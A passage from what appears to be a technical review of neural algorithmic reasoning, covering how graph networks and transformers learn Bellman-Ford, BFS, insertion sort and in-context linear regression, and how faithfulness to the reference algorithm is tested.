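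They used graph attention networks, in which each node takes a weighted average over its neighbours. The network computes the weights, called attention, from the nodes and edges. The compiled Bellman-Ford network stores four numbers at each node: its distance, whether the search has reached it, its predecessor and its identity. Each node attends to the reached neighbour that gives the smallest total distance, and a node with no reached neighbour keeps its state. In round 2 of the example, B would attend to C, and D would attend to B. About 500 parameters are enough for either Bellman-Ford or BFS.

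Compiling the algorithm also exposed a weakness in the standard design. Edge weights affect where the attention goes but are not part of the values that a node collects, so a node has no natural place to add an edge's length to a distance. Saldyt and Kambhampati added a path for this information so that the compiled network could keep a running distance. A trained network without that path might leak edge information through the attention, or its decoder, which has access to the edges, might do the addition instead.

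A compiled network is a reliable standard only if the compiler is correct. In *Compiling to linear neurons*, Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues (2025) prove that their compiler for Cajal, a small programming language they designed, is correct, meaning that the compiled neurons produce the encoded result of the program. The encoding represents true as (1, 0), false as (0, 1) and functions as matrices, so "not" becomes the matrix that swaps the two entries. Cajal handles only Booleans and functions built on them, which is much less than a graph algorithm needs.

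### Good outputs, poor traces

Saldyt and Kambhampati trained at least 128 networks on the benchmark to see how much the results depended on chance. The table gives the average score on the larger test graphs, with the standard deviation where there is one. The last row is the original benchmark result for the same type of network.

| Training | BFS | DFS | Bellman-Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| With traces, several settings pooled | 94.8% ± 7.2 | 11.8% ± 3.5 | 86.6% ± 6.0 |
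| Without traces | 98.7% ± 1.0 | 16.5% ± 2.5 | 90.1% ± 1.2 |
| With traces, original benchmark | 99.0% | 11.8% | 87.9% |

The gap between the first two rows is unreliable evidence that traces do harm, because the first row pools runs with slightly different training settings, for example with and without regularisation (a penalty on the weights). This pooling lowers the BFS and Bellman-Ford averages and widens their spread. Compared with the original benchmark, training without traces makes almost no difference for BFS and adds a few points for the other two. It is safer to conclude that networks can learn to produce these outputs about equally well without training on the intermediate states.

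DFS scores about 99% on graphs of the sizes used in training, like the other two algorithms, and fails only on larger ones. Its traces are longer and more complicated, so Saldyt and Kambhampati tested whether that caused the failure. They lengthened the BFS traces by making BFS visit one neighbour at a time, and it still scored 92.9%. When they cut the DFS traces down to predecessors and visited nodes, DFS still scored only 11.7%. They tentatively suggest that training finds an algorithm more easily when many of its steps can run in parallel, as in BFS. Researchers suspect that DFS has no such parallel version.

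Saldyt and Kambhampati used two measures of faithfulness to compare the network's inner workings with the algorithm. *Trace prediction accuracy* is how often the decoders output the correct intermediate states. *Attention mechanism accuracy* is how well the learned attention matches the attention that the algorithm calls for. The first evaluates the values and the second evaluates the operation that produces them, so a network could in principle do well on one and badly on the other.

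Even the networks trained on traces predicted them well only early in a run. The Bellman-Ford predictions then got worse, and the BFS predictions went wrong quickly even though the BFS outputs were nearly perfect. The learned attention slightly resembled the algorithm's attention in the first steps, then diverged from it. Across the trained networks, output accuracy was not strongly related to how well they predicted the traces or how closely their attention matched the algorithm's. Saldyt and Kambhampati conclude that the networks don't really use the traces as intended.

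Matching attention is a demanding criterion, though, because it compares a network with one implementation of the algorithm, and networks can reach the same accuracy through different internal circuits. The compiled network selects one neighbour and keeps each variable in a single number, whereas trained networks usually spread information over many activations. Different attention is therefore good evidence that a network differs from the compiled version, but weaker evidence that it isn't running Bellman-Ford.

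### When the decoder may be at fault

A network may also predict a trace badly despite having computed the intermediate steps. Saldyt and Kambhampati note that a network with such good BFS results has plausibly learned to track which nodes it has reached. The errors may arise in decoding its internal state into a trace. The trace and the output have separate decoders, so the output decoder can succeed where the hint decoder, which predicts the trace, fails. In BFS, the last entry of the trace contains the same predecessors as the output. If the hint decoder gets these wrong and the output decoder gets them right, the necessary information was available and the hint decoder didn't extract it.

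A decoder can also do too much of the computation. According to Saldyt and Kambhampati, a surprising amount happens in the decoding layers, some of which combine pairs of nodes with the edge between them. A result in the original benchmark supports this. Veličković and colleagues tested Deep Sets, a network in which no node receives messages from any other, and it scored 98.6% on BFS even though it can't spread a search through the graph. Presumably its decoder guesses each node's predecessor from which nodes are connected, and in these random graphs the guess is nearly always right. The same network scored 51.3% on Bellman-Ford, where the decoder would also need the accumulated distances.

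The extra path for edge information raised the average Bellman-Ford score from 86.6% to 90.7%, although part of that rise may have nothing to do with the path, because the 86.6% is again the pooled figure. The best run barely changed, from 92.2% to 92.7%. Trained networks can evidently reach their usual best score without a natural place to store a running distance, which fits the idea that they compute distances in the decoder or approximate them in some other way.

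Researchers could train a new probe, with the controls described earlier, to look for the missing values, and then intervene to test whether the network uses them. In the four-node example, they could take the activations that encode B's distance of 3 after round 2 and replace them with activations that encode 1. If the network runs Bellman-Ford, D's distance in the next round should be 2 instead of 4.

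The compiled networks show that training missed a solution that existed. Saldyt and Kambhampati trained 1,024 tiny networks with four numbers per node, the size at which they had compiled Bellman-Ford exactly. With the design changes that made compiling easier, these networks averaged 74.4%, and the best reached 88.8%. Starting from the exact solution didn't reliably help either. When they trained compiled networks further, average scores fell to about 81% and 82% in the two experiments and varied widely between runs.

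### Training that forces Bellman-Ford

In *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) got a much more favourable result for the same algorithm. They used message-passing networks that take the minimum over neighbours, trained them to predict distances, and chose the training graphs so that only Bellman-Ford would fit.

Their simplest case has just five parameters:

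$$h_v = \sigma\Big(r \min_{u \in N(v)} \sigma\big(p\,x_u + q\,w_{uv} + b_1\big) + b_2\Big)$$

The number $x_u$ is the current distance of node $u$, and $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The network performs a Bellman-Ford round if $r$ is positive, $rp = rq = 1$ and $rb_1 + b_2 = 0$. Many settings meet these conditions, because doubling $p$, $q$ and $b_1$ and halving $r$ leaves $rp$, $rq$ and $rb_1$ unchanged.

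Now train it on four graphs that each have a single edge, with weights 2, 4, 6 and 8. The source starts at 0 and the other node at a large number that stands for infinity. After one round, the second node should hold the weight of the edge, $a$. If the message from the source is the smaller one and $\sigma$ doesn't cut anything off, the output is

$$rq \cdot a + (rb_1 + b_2)$$

For this to equal $a$ at two different weights, the slope $rq$ must be 1 and the constant $rb_1 + b_2$ must be 0. The formula fails only if the node's own message is the smaller one or $\sigma$ sets the message from the source to zero. In each case the output doesn't depend on $a$, so it can be right for at most one weight. The formula therefore holds for at least two of the four weights. The same argument with four two-edge graphs then gives $rp = 1$.

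Thus, if the network fits the eight tiny graphs perfectly, it performs a correct Bellman-Ford round on every allowed graph, however large. Nerem and colleagues also prove that if every error on the eight graphs is below $\epsilon/20$, for an $\epsilon$ below 1, then every output on any allowed graph lies between $(1-\epsilon)x - \epsilon$ and $(1+\epsilon)x + \epsilon$, where $x$ is the correct distance.

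### What sparsity does

Realistic networks have thousands of parameters and can fit a few small graphs in countless ways. The main theorem therefore adds a penalty for every parameter that isn't zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \text{mean absolute error} + \eta\,\lVert\theta\rVert_0$$

The L0 penalty $\lVert\theta\rVert_0$ counts the nonzero parameters, and $\eta$ sets how much each one is penalized. Nerem and colleagues first show that a network with $L$ message-passing layers can run $K$ rounds of Bellman-Ford with $mL + mK + K$ nonzero parameters, where $m$ is the number of layers in each of the small networks inside it. When $L$, $K$ and $m$ are all 2, the total is 10.

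They then show that no network with fewer nonzero parameters can fit their training graphs accurately. One training graph requires every update network to pass a signal on. Another requires $K$ layers to respond to both a neighbour's state and an edge weight. Since Bellman-Ford fits the data perfectly at the lowest possible cost, it reaches the minimum of the loss. A network close enough to that minimum can't afford even one extra nonzero parameter, and with so few of them its whole computation reduces to

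$$\bar{h}_v^{(k)} = \mu_k \min_{u \in N(v)} \left( \bar{h}_u^{(k-1)} + \nu_k w_{uv} \right)$$

with one pair of numbers $\mu_k$ and $\nu_k$ per round. The remaining training graphs are accurate only if these numbers make the formula agree with Bellman-Ford, apart from a change of scale that later rounds undo. For instance, a network may store three times each distance after the first round and divide by three in the second. Its mean squared error against the reference trace would be large, although a linear probe would recover the distances perfectly.

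If the loss is within $\epsilon$ of its minimum, the theorem guarantees that every output is within a factor of $1 \pm M\epsilon$ of the correct distance, where $M$ is the number of reachable nodes in the training set. The theorem assumes that edge weights are never negative and add up to less than the number that stands for infinity. The network must take minimums and have at least as many layers as there are rounds to learn, the training data must include the special graphs, and $\epsilon$ must be smaller than $\eta$, which has its own upper limit. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach such a low loss.

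Gradient descent can't directly minimise the number of nonzero parameters, because that number doesn't change smoothly, so in their experiments Nerem and colleagues used an L1 penalty instead. This is the sum of the absolute values of the parameters, and minimising it also pushes many of them to zero. They trained a two-layer network on two rounds of Bellman-Ford, with and without the penalty. The table gives the average relative error in the predicted distances.

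| Test | Without L1 | With L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 mixed graphs, up to 200 nodes, two rounds | 0.288 | 0.006 |
| Sparse random graphs, 1,000 nodes, two rounds | 0.0183 | 0.0035 |
| Sparse random graphs, 1,000 nodes, six rounds | 0.0951 | 0.0041 |

In the six-round test, the network ran three times, with its distances fed back in each time. The error on the 1,000-node graphs grew about fivefold without the penalty and hardly changed with it. On a single pass over sparse graphs, the unpenalised network was off by only 2%, and judged by that test alone, it would have looked like a reasonable copy of the algorithm.

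The L1 network also reached an L0 loss low enough to satisfy the theorem, so the guarantee applies to a trained network. Its weights had the expected pattern, in which the first layer scales distances and edges by the same factor and the second layer scales distances by the inverse of that factor.

Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, have since proved a similar theorem with a weighted L1 penalty, which gradient descent can minimise directly. The theorem requires only $K + 1$ training graphs, all of them simple paths. But the network must have exactly $K$ message-passing layers, and the penalty and some edge weights grow exponentially with $K$. They also give conditions for learning other algorithms, including ones for minimum spanning trees, but prove only that a suitable training set exists for these. None of their theorems guarantees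 that gradient descent will find a good enough solution.

### Weights compared with traces

A matching trace is evidence only about the graphs tested, and the network might still diverge from Bellman-Ford on a graph with longer paths or heavier edges. The proof by Nerem and colleagues covers every graph that meets its assumptions, because the network's weights are the same for every input. It also shows that the network uses the distances it stores, which a matching trace alone can't show. Once the computation reduces to the formula with $\mu_k$ and $\nu_k$, each round's output depends only on the previous distances and the edge weights. The theorem's conclusion covers only the outputs, but the steps of the proof establish the intermediate values.

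*MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) checked this theory by repeating the training setup and using an automated method to find which of the trained network's 18,240 connections mattered. The method found the 10 that the theory predicts. With only those 10, the network had a test error of 0.055, compared with 0.058 for the full network. Removing them raised the error above 20,000.

They also trained a network on two tasks at once, predicting distances and predicting which nodes the source can reach. The second task is normally a job for BFS, and the network's accuracy on it was 100% on a large test set of graphs unlike the training data. The weights showed that it didn't run a separate search. It computed the distances and then calculated

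$$\text{reachability score} = 2.6463 - 0.2927 \times \text{internal distance}$$

where a positive score means "reachable". A BFS trace would probably not expose this shortcut. Bellman-Ford gives a node a finite distance in the same round in which BFS first reaches it, so a cutoff on distance produces the correct list of reached nodes after every step, as long as the distances are small. But the score turns negative at an internal distance of about 9. In a graph with heavy enough edges, the network would therefore label a node directly connected to the source as unreachable.

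## Insertion sort

Every correct sorting method returns the same list for the same input, so the final answer gives no information about which method produced it. The methods differ only in the states they pass through. Insertion sort keeps a sorted stretch at the left end of the list and adds one number to it at a time. An index $j$ marks the position of the number to be added. A second index, $k$, follows that number as it moves left, and $i = k - 1$ is the position just before it. If the number at $i$ is larger than the number at $k$, the two swap places and both indices move one position left. Otherwise the number has reached its place, and $j$ moves on. For the list (2, 4, 6, 3, 7), the reference trace is:

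| Comparison | $j$ | $i$, $k$ | Numbers compared | Result | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1, 2 | 2 and 4 | stay | 2, 4, 6, 3, 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 2, 3 | 4 and 6 | stay | 2, 4, 6, 3, 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 3, 4 | 6 and 3 | swap | 2, 4, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2, 3 | 4 and 3 | swap | 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 |
| 5 | 4 | 1, 2 | 2 and 3 | stay | 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 |
| 6 | 5 | 4, 5 | 6 and 7 | stay | 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 |

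Selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining number and swaps it into place, goes through (2, 3, 6, 4, 7) instead. Bubble sort, which sweeps along the list and swaps neighbours that are out of order, produces the same lists as insertion sort on this input, because only the 3 is out of place and it has to move left one position at a time. To distinguish these two algorithms, a check on this example has to include the indices as well as the lists.

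The hints in the CLRS benchmark include $i$ and $j$. The hints represent the list by pointers from each number to its predecessor in the current order, and the output is the final set of pointers. The benchmark's trace is coarser than the table because Veličković and colleagues record each insertion as a single step. Comparisons 3 to 5 in the table become one step, and a list of 16 numbers takes 15 steps.

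### Sorted too early

In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (September 2026), Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained the benchmark's standard network on insertion sort and recorded the output loss and the hint loss separately. Over 1,000 training steps, the output loss fell quickly, while the hint loss fluctuated but barely fell. Accuracy on one representative hint stayed low at all 15 steps of the run. The network had learned much of the output task without learning the hints well, though the hints might have improved later, since the benchmark's usual training is ten times as long.

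The second test, early decoding, used 64 lists of 16 numbers. Mylonas and Spyropoulos applied the output decoder to the network's state after every step instead of only the last, without changing the run. The decoder returned a fully sorted list for 5 of them at step 2, 13 at step 3, 32 at step 4 and 52 by step 10. Luck can't explain this, since 16 numbers have about 21 trillion possible orders.

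Of the 64 reference runs, 5 reached the sorted list at step 14 and the other 59 at step 15. This is about what insertion sort should give. A run finishes at step 14 if the last number is already the largest, which happens on average in one list out of 16, or 4 out of 64.

After four steps, insertion sort has put five numbers in order and hasn't processed the other eleven. The decoder recovered the complete order for half of the lists from the network's states at that point. This doesn't quite prove that the network had sorted them, because the network receives the original numbers again at every step, and a decoder that could sort would recover the order from those alone. But the same decoder succeeded on 5 lists at step 2 and on 52 by step 10, so the processing in between must have contributed a great deal. This and the poor hint predictions are good evidence that the states don't track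 insertion sort.

The decoder had learned to read only final states, so its failures are less reliable than its successes. When it fails at step 4, the order may be present in a form it can't read, and the counts may therefore be too low. Researchers can avoid this by training a separate readout for each step, as they have done with transformers that perform linear regression.

### Which method, then?

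Early decoding doesn't identify the network's procedure, as Mylonas and Spyropoulos acknowledge, but the network's speed rules out some candidates. Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković (2023) taught networks one parallel method, odd-even transposition sort, in *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution*. In odd rounds, it compares the numbers at positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, at the same time, and swaps the pairs that are out of order. In even rounds, it does the same starting with positions 2 and 3. It sorts (2, 4, 6, 3, 7) in two rounds. But a number can move only one position per round, so four rounds are far too few for most lists of 16.

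The standard network probably relies on longer connections, since the benchmark links every number to every other. In principle, a single round would then be enough. The network could compare each number with all the others and take the largest of the smaller ones, which is that number's predecessor in the sorted list. The network may have learned a rough version of this method, but no experiment has tested that.

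Insertion sort is poorly suited to a network that updates all its nodes at once. Engelmayer and colleagues point out that in a sequential algorithm, only about one node in $n$ does useful work at each step. The others have to learn to preserve their information and ignore incoming messages. Bubble sort, which is sequential, needs on the order of $n^2$ steps, while odd-even transposition sort, which is parallel, needs at most $n$. Networks trained on the parallel trace sorted more accurately.

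An earlier experiment found that hints have some effect on the order of the computation. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova decoded the states of networks trained on insertion sort at every step on lists of 64 elements, and counted the pointers that already matched the network's own final output, whether or not that output was correct. A network trained without hints settled nearly all its pointers in the first few steps, while one trained with hints settled them in a partly sequential order, closer to insertion sort. Even in the network trained with hints, the pointers from the hint decoder were only loosely related to the final output, although the last hint and the output are the same in a correct run.

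The final scores would not have shown this difference, because they averaged 75.3% with hints and 77.3% without, and individual runs varied by more than this gap. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also built a better network without hints, which scored about 91% whether it ran for as many steps as insertion sort or the many more that bubble sort needs. This is what one would expect if the extra steps did little.

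Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also found a way to constrain the intermediate states without choosing an algorithm. Any method that sorts by comparing numbers takes the same steps on (2, 4, 6, 3, 7) as on (10, 30, 31, 12, 90), because the two lists have the same relative order. So they added a training penalty for differences between a network's states on such pairs of lists at each step. The score rose from 90.7% to 98.7%.

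### Roles in four bits

Mylonas and Spyropoulos then designed a network that follows the finer trace, with one comparison per step. Each position in the list is a node connected only to its immediate neighbours. It holds a number and a four-bit code for its current role:

| Code | Role |
|---|---|
| 1000 | $i$, the left number in the comparison |
| 0001 | $k$, the right number in the comparison |
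| 0100 | $j$, the place where the current insertion began |
| 0101 | $j$ and $k$ together, at the start of an insertion |
| 0010 | next in line to become $j$ |
| 0000 | no role |

Just before comparison 4 in the example, the five positions have the codes 0000, 1000, 0001, 0100 and 0010.

The numbers and the roles change by separate mechanisms. For the numbers, every link between neighbours has a gate in each direction. A small network opens or closes the gate, using the roles at both ends and a bit that is 1 if the sender's number is larger than the receiver's. If $s_v$ is the number at node $v$ and $g_{mv}$ is 1 when the gate from neighbour $m$ is open and 0 when it is closed, the new number is

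$$s_v^{\text{new}} = \sum_{m} g_{mv}\, s_m + \Big(1 - \sum_{m} g_{mv}\Big) s_v$$

In comparison 4, both gates between the 4 and the 3 should open, so that each node takes the other's number. A node keeps its number when all its gates are closed.

Neighbouring nodes exchange messages to update the roles, which is enough to move $i$ and $k$ one position to the left but not to end an insertion. During comparisons 4 and 5, position 5 holds the number 7 and is next in line, and its only neighbour holds the number 6 and the role $j$. Position 5 has to keep waiting after comparison 4 and become the new $j$ after comparison 5, but nothing in its surroundings distinguishes the two cases. The design therefore includes a *virtual node*, which collects information from all the links and sends a summary to every position, so that the whole list can receive the signal that the insertion is finished.

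At the end of the step, four linear layers turn each node's activations into the four bits of its next role. The network then discards the activations, so each node carries only these four bits and a number into the next step. This leaves very little room to prepare the final answer early. The benchmark's standard network has plenty of room to do so because it usually passes on 128 continuous activations per node.

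The network was trained with teacher forcing, with separate losses for the roles, the numbers and the virtual node's prediction of whether the insertion was finished. In tests, it ran on its own outputs. After training only on lists of 16, it scored 100% at lengths 16, 64 and 128 on all three measures: the share of correct role codes, the share of numbers in the right position and the share of lists fully sorted. Sorting a random list of 16 takes about 73 comparisons, and sorting a list of 128 takes about 4,200. If the network made independent errors at an average rate of one in 6,000 steps, about half of the runs at length 128 would contain at least one.

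Without the loss on the virtual node, the network sorted 0% of the lists, even at length 16. The virtual node could still collect the necessary information, and the loss on the roles already penalised the network for ending an insertion at the wrong time. But training did not produce a usable signal until the virtual node had its own target.

The success also depended on how much of insertion sort the designers had supplied. The links allow only swaps between neighbours, the codes denote the algorithm's own indices, and the comparison bits indicate which of two numbers is larger, so the network need not learn to compare them. The network still had to learn how the roles and comparison results determine the next swap and the next roles. Mylonas and Spyropoulos present this as a trade-off, since the extra structure makes the execution reliable but requires knowing the solution in advance. The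 experiment is therefore evidence that a trained network can execute insertion sort faithfully, but it provides little evidence about whether ordinary training would teach a network to do so.

### Testing every transition

A perfect score at length 128 covers only a sample of lists. The insertion-sort network borrows its main ideas from *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, in which Rodionov and Prokhorenkova went further and checked every transition their networks could make. They worked with graph algorithms rather than sorting. Every node and edge in their networks is always in one of a finite set of states, and the set is the same for graphs of every size.

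Finite states alone would not make the check possible, because with ordinary attention the number of different weighted averages a node can receive grows without limit as graphs get larger. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova used *hard attention*, in which each node takes a message from only the neighbour with the highest score. The next state then depends only on the node's current state and that message, so the number of cases is finite.

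The project page for *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* works through breadth-first search as a small example. Each node is either discovered or undiscovered, and each edge either is or isn't a pointer to a parent. The first check is that an undiscovered node always selects a message from a discovered neighbour if it has one. The next check covers the four combinations of the node's state and the sender's state. An undiscovered node should become discovered if the sender is discovered and stay undiscovered otherwise, and a discovered node should never change. A similar short list covers the edges.

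If the starting state and every possible transition are right, then by induction every state in the run is right. In the formula for the probability of a correct trace, every $\epsilon_t$ is zero. The usual gap between teacher-forced and free-running tests disappears, because the network can never reach a state that the tests didn't cover. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked their trained networks this way, which guarantees correct runs on graphs of any size.

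The guarantee has several conditions. Edge weights and other continuous numbers can take infinitely many values, so the network must not process them freely. In this design, they only determine which edge gets a "best" flag, for example the edge with the smallest weight. The tester has to confirm that the flag raises an edge's attention score for every pair of states. Fixed operations outside the learned part do any arithmetic, such as adding two distances, and the network only controls when they are applied. The states must contain everything the reference algorithm needs for its next step, and the algorithm itself must be correct. The number of steps comes from outside the network.

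The design also doesn't guarantee that training will find the right transitions. Training with hints did find them. Networks trained this way on graphs of at most 16 nodes solved every test graph for six tasks, at sizes up to 1,600 nodes. At 1,600 nodes, an ordinary graph network got 98.5% of the nodes right in breadth-first search but got no graph entirely right. Without hints, the discrete networks never reached a perfect score even on breadth-first search. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova inspected the best of these and found that a network with $k$ node states mostly used them to label nodes by distance from the source, and made mistakes at distances above $k$.

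The same method would cover only part of the insertion-sort network. Its swap gates depend on two roles and one comparison bit, so a tester could check every case, of which there are at most 6 × 6 × 2 = 72. The method would not cover the virtual node, because that node takes a weighted average over all the links in the list. If the link that matters has 1,000 times the weight of any other, and each link is counted once in each direction, it receives 97% of the total weight in a list of 16, 80% in a list of 128 and only 9% in a list of 5,000. The signal that ends an insertion could therefore fade in very long lists, and tests at length 128 would not reveal this.

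Some neural networks that sort have a full guarantee. Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, trained a network that sorts by calling small subprograms, such as one that compares two neighbours and swaps them if necessary. The network carries a continuous hidden state from step to step, so its behaviour late in a long loop could depend on all the earlier steps. But every subprogram starts with a blank hidden state, so Cai and colleagues replaced the loops with subprograms that call themselves. Each decision then depends on only a few earlier steps.

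Cai and colleagues trained the network on bubble sort with lists of two numbers. The version with ordinary loops sorted 7% of lists of three, while the version whose subprograms called themselves sorted every test list, up to length 90. A version in which only the outermost loop called itself sorted 23% of lists of three and none of length eight. They then worked out every sequence of inputs that a single call could receive and tested the network on lists that produced all of them. This proved that the network performs quicksort and a variant of bubble sort correctly at any length. The proof depends on that list of input sequences being complete, and for inputs such as images it would be far too long to test.

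Testing on longer inputs can't replace such an argument. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) studied finite controllers that read and write symbols on an unlimited grid. They proved that no general procedure can take any two such controllers and calculate a length such that, if the controllers agree on all inputs up to that length, they agree on all inputs. They also built a 14-state controller for binary addition that reproduces every step of the correct 11-state controller on numbers of up to three digits, but stops too early on longer ones.

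Papazov and colleagues extracted a finite controller from each of their own networks, because the networks kept a continuous state. A program checked the controller's transitions, and a proof by induction extended the result to inputs of any length. That proof applies to the controller, and for one type of network, extending it to the network itself requires two further conditions. The network's state must always stay within some distance $\varepsilon$ of the controller's, and the correct action's score must exceed every other action's by more than $\varepsilon + 2\rho$, where $\rho$ is the largest rounding error in a score. Experiments support these conditions, but Papazov and colleagues have not proved them for every input. Networks that convert their state back to a discrete code after every step don't need the first condition, because small deviations can't accumulate from one step to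 the next.

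## Linear regression inside a transformer

The states of insertion sort are easy to recognise because each one is a list in a definite order. A network that solves a numerical problem may instead improve an estimate slightly at each layer, and several solvers can produce similar intermediate estimates. The best-studied example is linear regression *in context*, where a transformer receives example pairs (x, y) followed by a new x and has to predict the new y. Each prompt follows a different linear rule, y = w·x, and the network's own weights stay fixed, so it has to work out the rule in a single pass through its layers.

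The hypothesis is that successive layers perform successive iterations of a known solver. The solver's estimates then form a reference trace that researchers can compare with each layer.

### Two solvers with the same answer

Suppose the rows of a matrix $X$ are the example inputs and $y$ is the list of their targets. The least-squares solution is the $w$ that minimises the error $\frac{1}{2}\lVert Xw-y\rVert^2$. The matrix $S = X^\top X$ gives how sharply this error curves in each direction. If $S$ has an inverse, the solution is $S^{-1}X^\top y$.

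*Gradient descent* never computes the inverse. It starts at $w_0 = 0$ and repeatedly moves downhill with step size $\eta$:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\,(S w_k - X^\top y)$$

*Newton's iteration* improves an estimate $M_k$ of the inverse and uses it to calculate the weights:

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k X^\top y$$

With a single input variable, $S$ is just a number. Take a curvature of 2, a step size of 0.1 and a Newton start of $M_0 = 0.1$. Each gradient step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8. Each Newton iteration squares the remaining error. As fractions of the correct weight, the errors are:

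| Estimate | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.512 | 0.410 |
| Newton's iteration | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.410 | 0.168 |

Both solvers approach the same answer, so only their intermediate estimates can distinguish them, and some of those coincide. Newton's third estimate equals gradient descent's fourth, and Newton's fourth equals gradient descent's eighth. In general, $k$ Newton iterations from this start give the same result as $2^k$ gradient steps. This is true in any number of dimensions if $M_0$ is $\eta$ times the identity matrix, though not exactly for other starting matrices. One layer's estimate may therefore fit either solver, so the evidence has to come from how fast the estimates improve from layer to layer.

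### Weights that would do the job

The gradient-descent account came first, partly because one gradient step fits so neatly into an attention layer. Starting from zero, the first step gives $w_1 = \eta\sum_i y_i x_i$, and the prediction for a new input $x$ is

$$\eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

An attention layer scores every earlier position against the current one and adds up their values, weighted by the scores. If the score is $x_i \cdot x$ and the value is $y_i$, the layer computes $\sum_i (x_i \cdot x)\, y_i$. This is exact for *linear attention*, which leaves out the softmax, the function that normally turns scores into positive weights adding up to 1.

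*How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reviews these early results. Von Oswald and colleagues found in 2022 that a trained layer of linear attention behaved very much like one step of gradient descent. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proves that the best possible single layer performs one step of *preconditioned* gradient descent, in which a matrix rescales the gradient to even out the curvature. For deeper networks, its optimality result covers only those with two layers and a restricted class of sparse weights.

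A transformer can also run Newton's iteration. Giannou and colleagues constructed weights that perform one iteration with two layers of linear attention. Like the compiled Bellman-Ford networks, such constructions prove that an architecture can run an algorithm, but a trained network may do something else.

### Matching layers to iterations

Fu, Chen and colleagues compared a trained network with both solvers, layer by layer, in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023). They trained a 12-layer transformer with ordinary softmax attention on prompts of up to 40 noiseless examples, each with 20 input variables. The network's last step is a linear readout of the final activations, so to get a prediction from an earlier layer, they froze the rest of the network and trained a new readout for that layer.

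They then compared the network's errors over a prompt with those of each solver, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of errors are proportional. For each layer, they looked for the number of solver steps that gave the highest similarity. They also fitted a weight vector to each layer's predictions on many new inputs and compared it with the solver's weights.

The table gives the best-matching number of steps and, in brackets, the similarity of the errors. It includes a third solver, *conjugate gradient*, which also uses gradients but chooses directions so that new steps don't undo earlier ones. Fu and colleagues checked gradient descent only at 1 step and at multiples of 50, so its early step counts are rough.

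| Layer | Newton's iteration | Conjugate gradient | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 (0.929) | 1 (0.937) | 1 (0.870) |
| 5 | 8 (0.927) | 4 (0.930) | 50 (0.905) |
| 7 | 14 (0.980) | 12 (0.982) | about 200 (0.974) |
| 9 | 20 (0.993) | 37 (0.994) | 900 (0.986) |

From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer matches the progress of about three Newton iterations. The number of conjugate-gradient steps needed to match a layer roughly triples every two layers, and gradient descent soon needs hundreds of steps per layer. Fu and colleagues conclude that the network converges at the rate of a *second-order* method, one that uses the curvature as well as the gradient. They don't claim that it runs Newton's iteration itself, because BFGS, which builds an approximation of the inverse curvature as it runs, converges at a similar rate.

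They repeated the test with inputs that varied 100 times as much in half of the directions as in the other half, with new random directions for every prompt. Gradient descent slows down in proportion to this ratio and needed about 2,000 steps to converge. The transformer still did about as well as 21 Newton iterations.

### How much the match can support

High similarity alone is weak evidence of which solver the transformer uses. In the table, conjugate gradient matches the errors slightly better than Newton's iteration in every row, so the case for a second-order method depends entirely on the step counts.

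The error measure can be misleading, as in the first two layers. Their errors have a similarity of 0.92 with those of an early Newton estimate and 0.95 with those of a single gradient step, but the weight vectors fitted to their predictions have almost no similarity to those of either solver. This is probably because a readout with no information about the rule predicts values near zero, so its error is nearly the whole target, as is the error of a solver that has barely started.

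Later layers have a similar problem. Fewer than 20 examples can't determine 20 weights, so even a perfect solver makes large errors on the first half of the prompt. Solvers that have nearly converged make mostly the same errors. With enough noiseless examples, their errors almost vanish and hardly affect the cosine.

The new readouts are less likely to miss information than the unchanged decoder in the sorting experiment, but they may produce a better prediction than the layer computed. Suppose every prompt had the curvature of 2 from the example and a layer held the result of one gradient step, which is 0.2 times the correct prediction. A fitted readout would multiply this result by 5, and the layer would appear to have computed the correct prediction itself.

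A fixed factor can't do this when the curvature varies between prompts, so the test with random directions is a useful safeguard. Fu and colleagues also trained new readouts for a 10-layer LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time. The first layer predicted as well as the last, so training new readouts doesn't by itself produce a steady improvement across layers. Neither result shows that later layers use the estimate the readout finds. Showing that would require an intervention.

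Giannou and colleagues avoided refitted readouts by training a separate network for each depth. These networks did better than Newton's method at small depths. However, a complete three-layer network may not compute the same thing as the first three layers of a deeper one, because it has to produce its answer by the third layer.

Even a perfect match in convergence rate would not show which operations the transformer performs. Newton's iteration belongs to a family of methods that raise the remaining error to the power $n$ at each step, with $n = 2$ for Newton. Three Newton iterations therefore raise the error to the eighth power. One step of the method with $n = 8$ does the same, so a layer that reduces the error as much as three Newton iterations could be performing either computation.

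Fu and colleagues' construction can't be what their network learned. It performs $k$ iterations in $k + 8$ layers, using three layers to set up the first estimate and five to read out the prediction. A 12-layer network built this way would perform only four iterations, whereas the trained network matches about 20 iterations by layer 9. The construction also replaces softmax with a simpler function and lets every position attend to later ones, which the trained network can't do.

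### Reading the update from the weights

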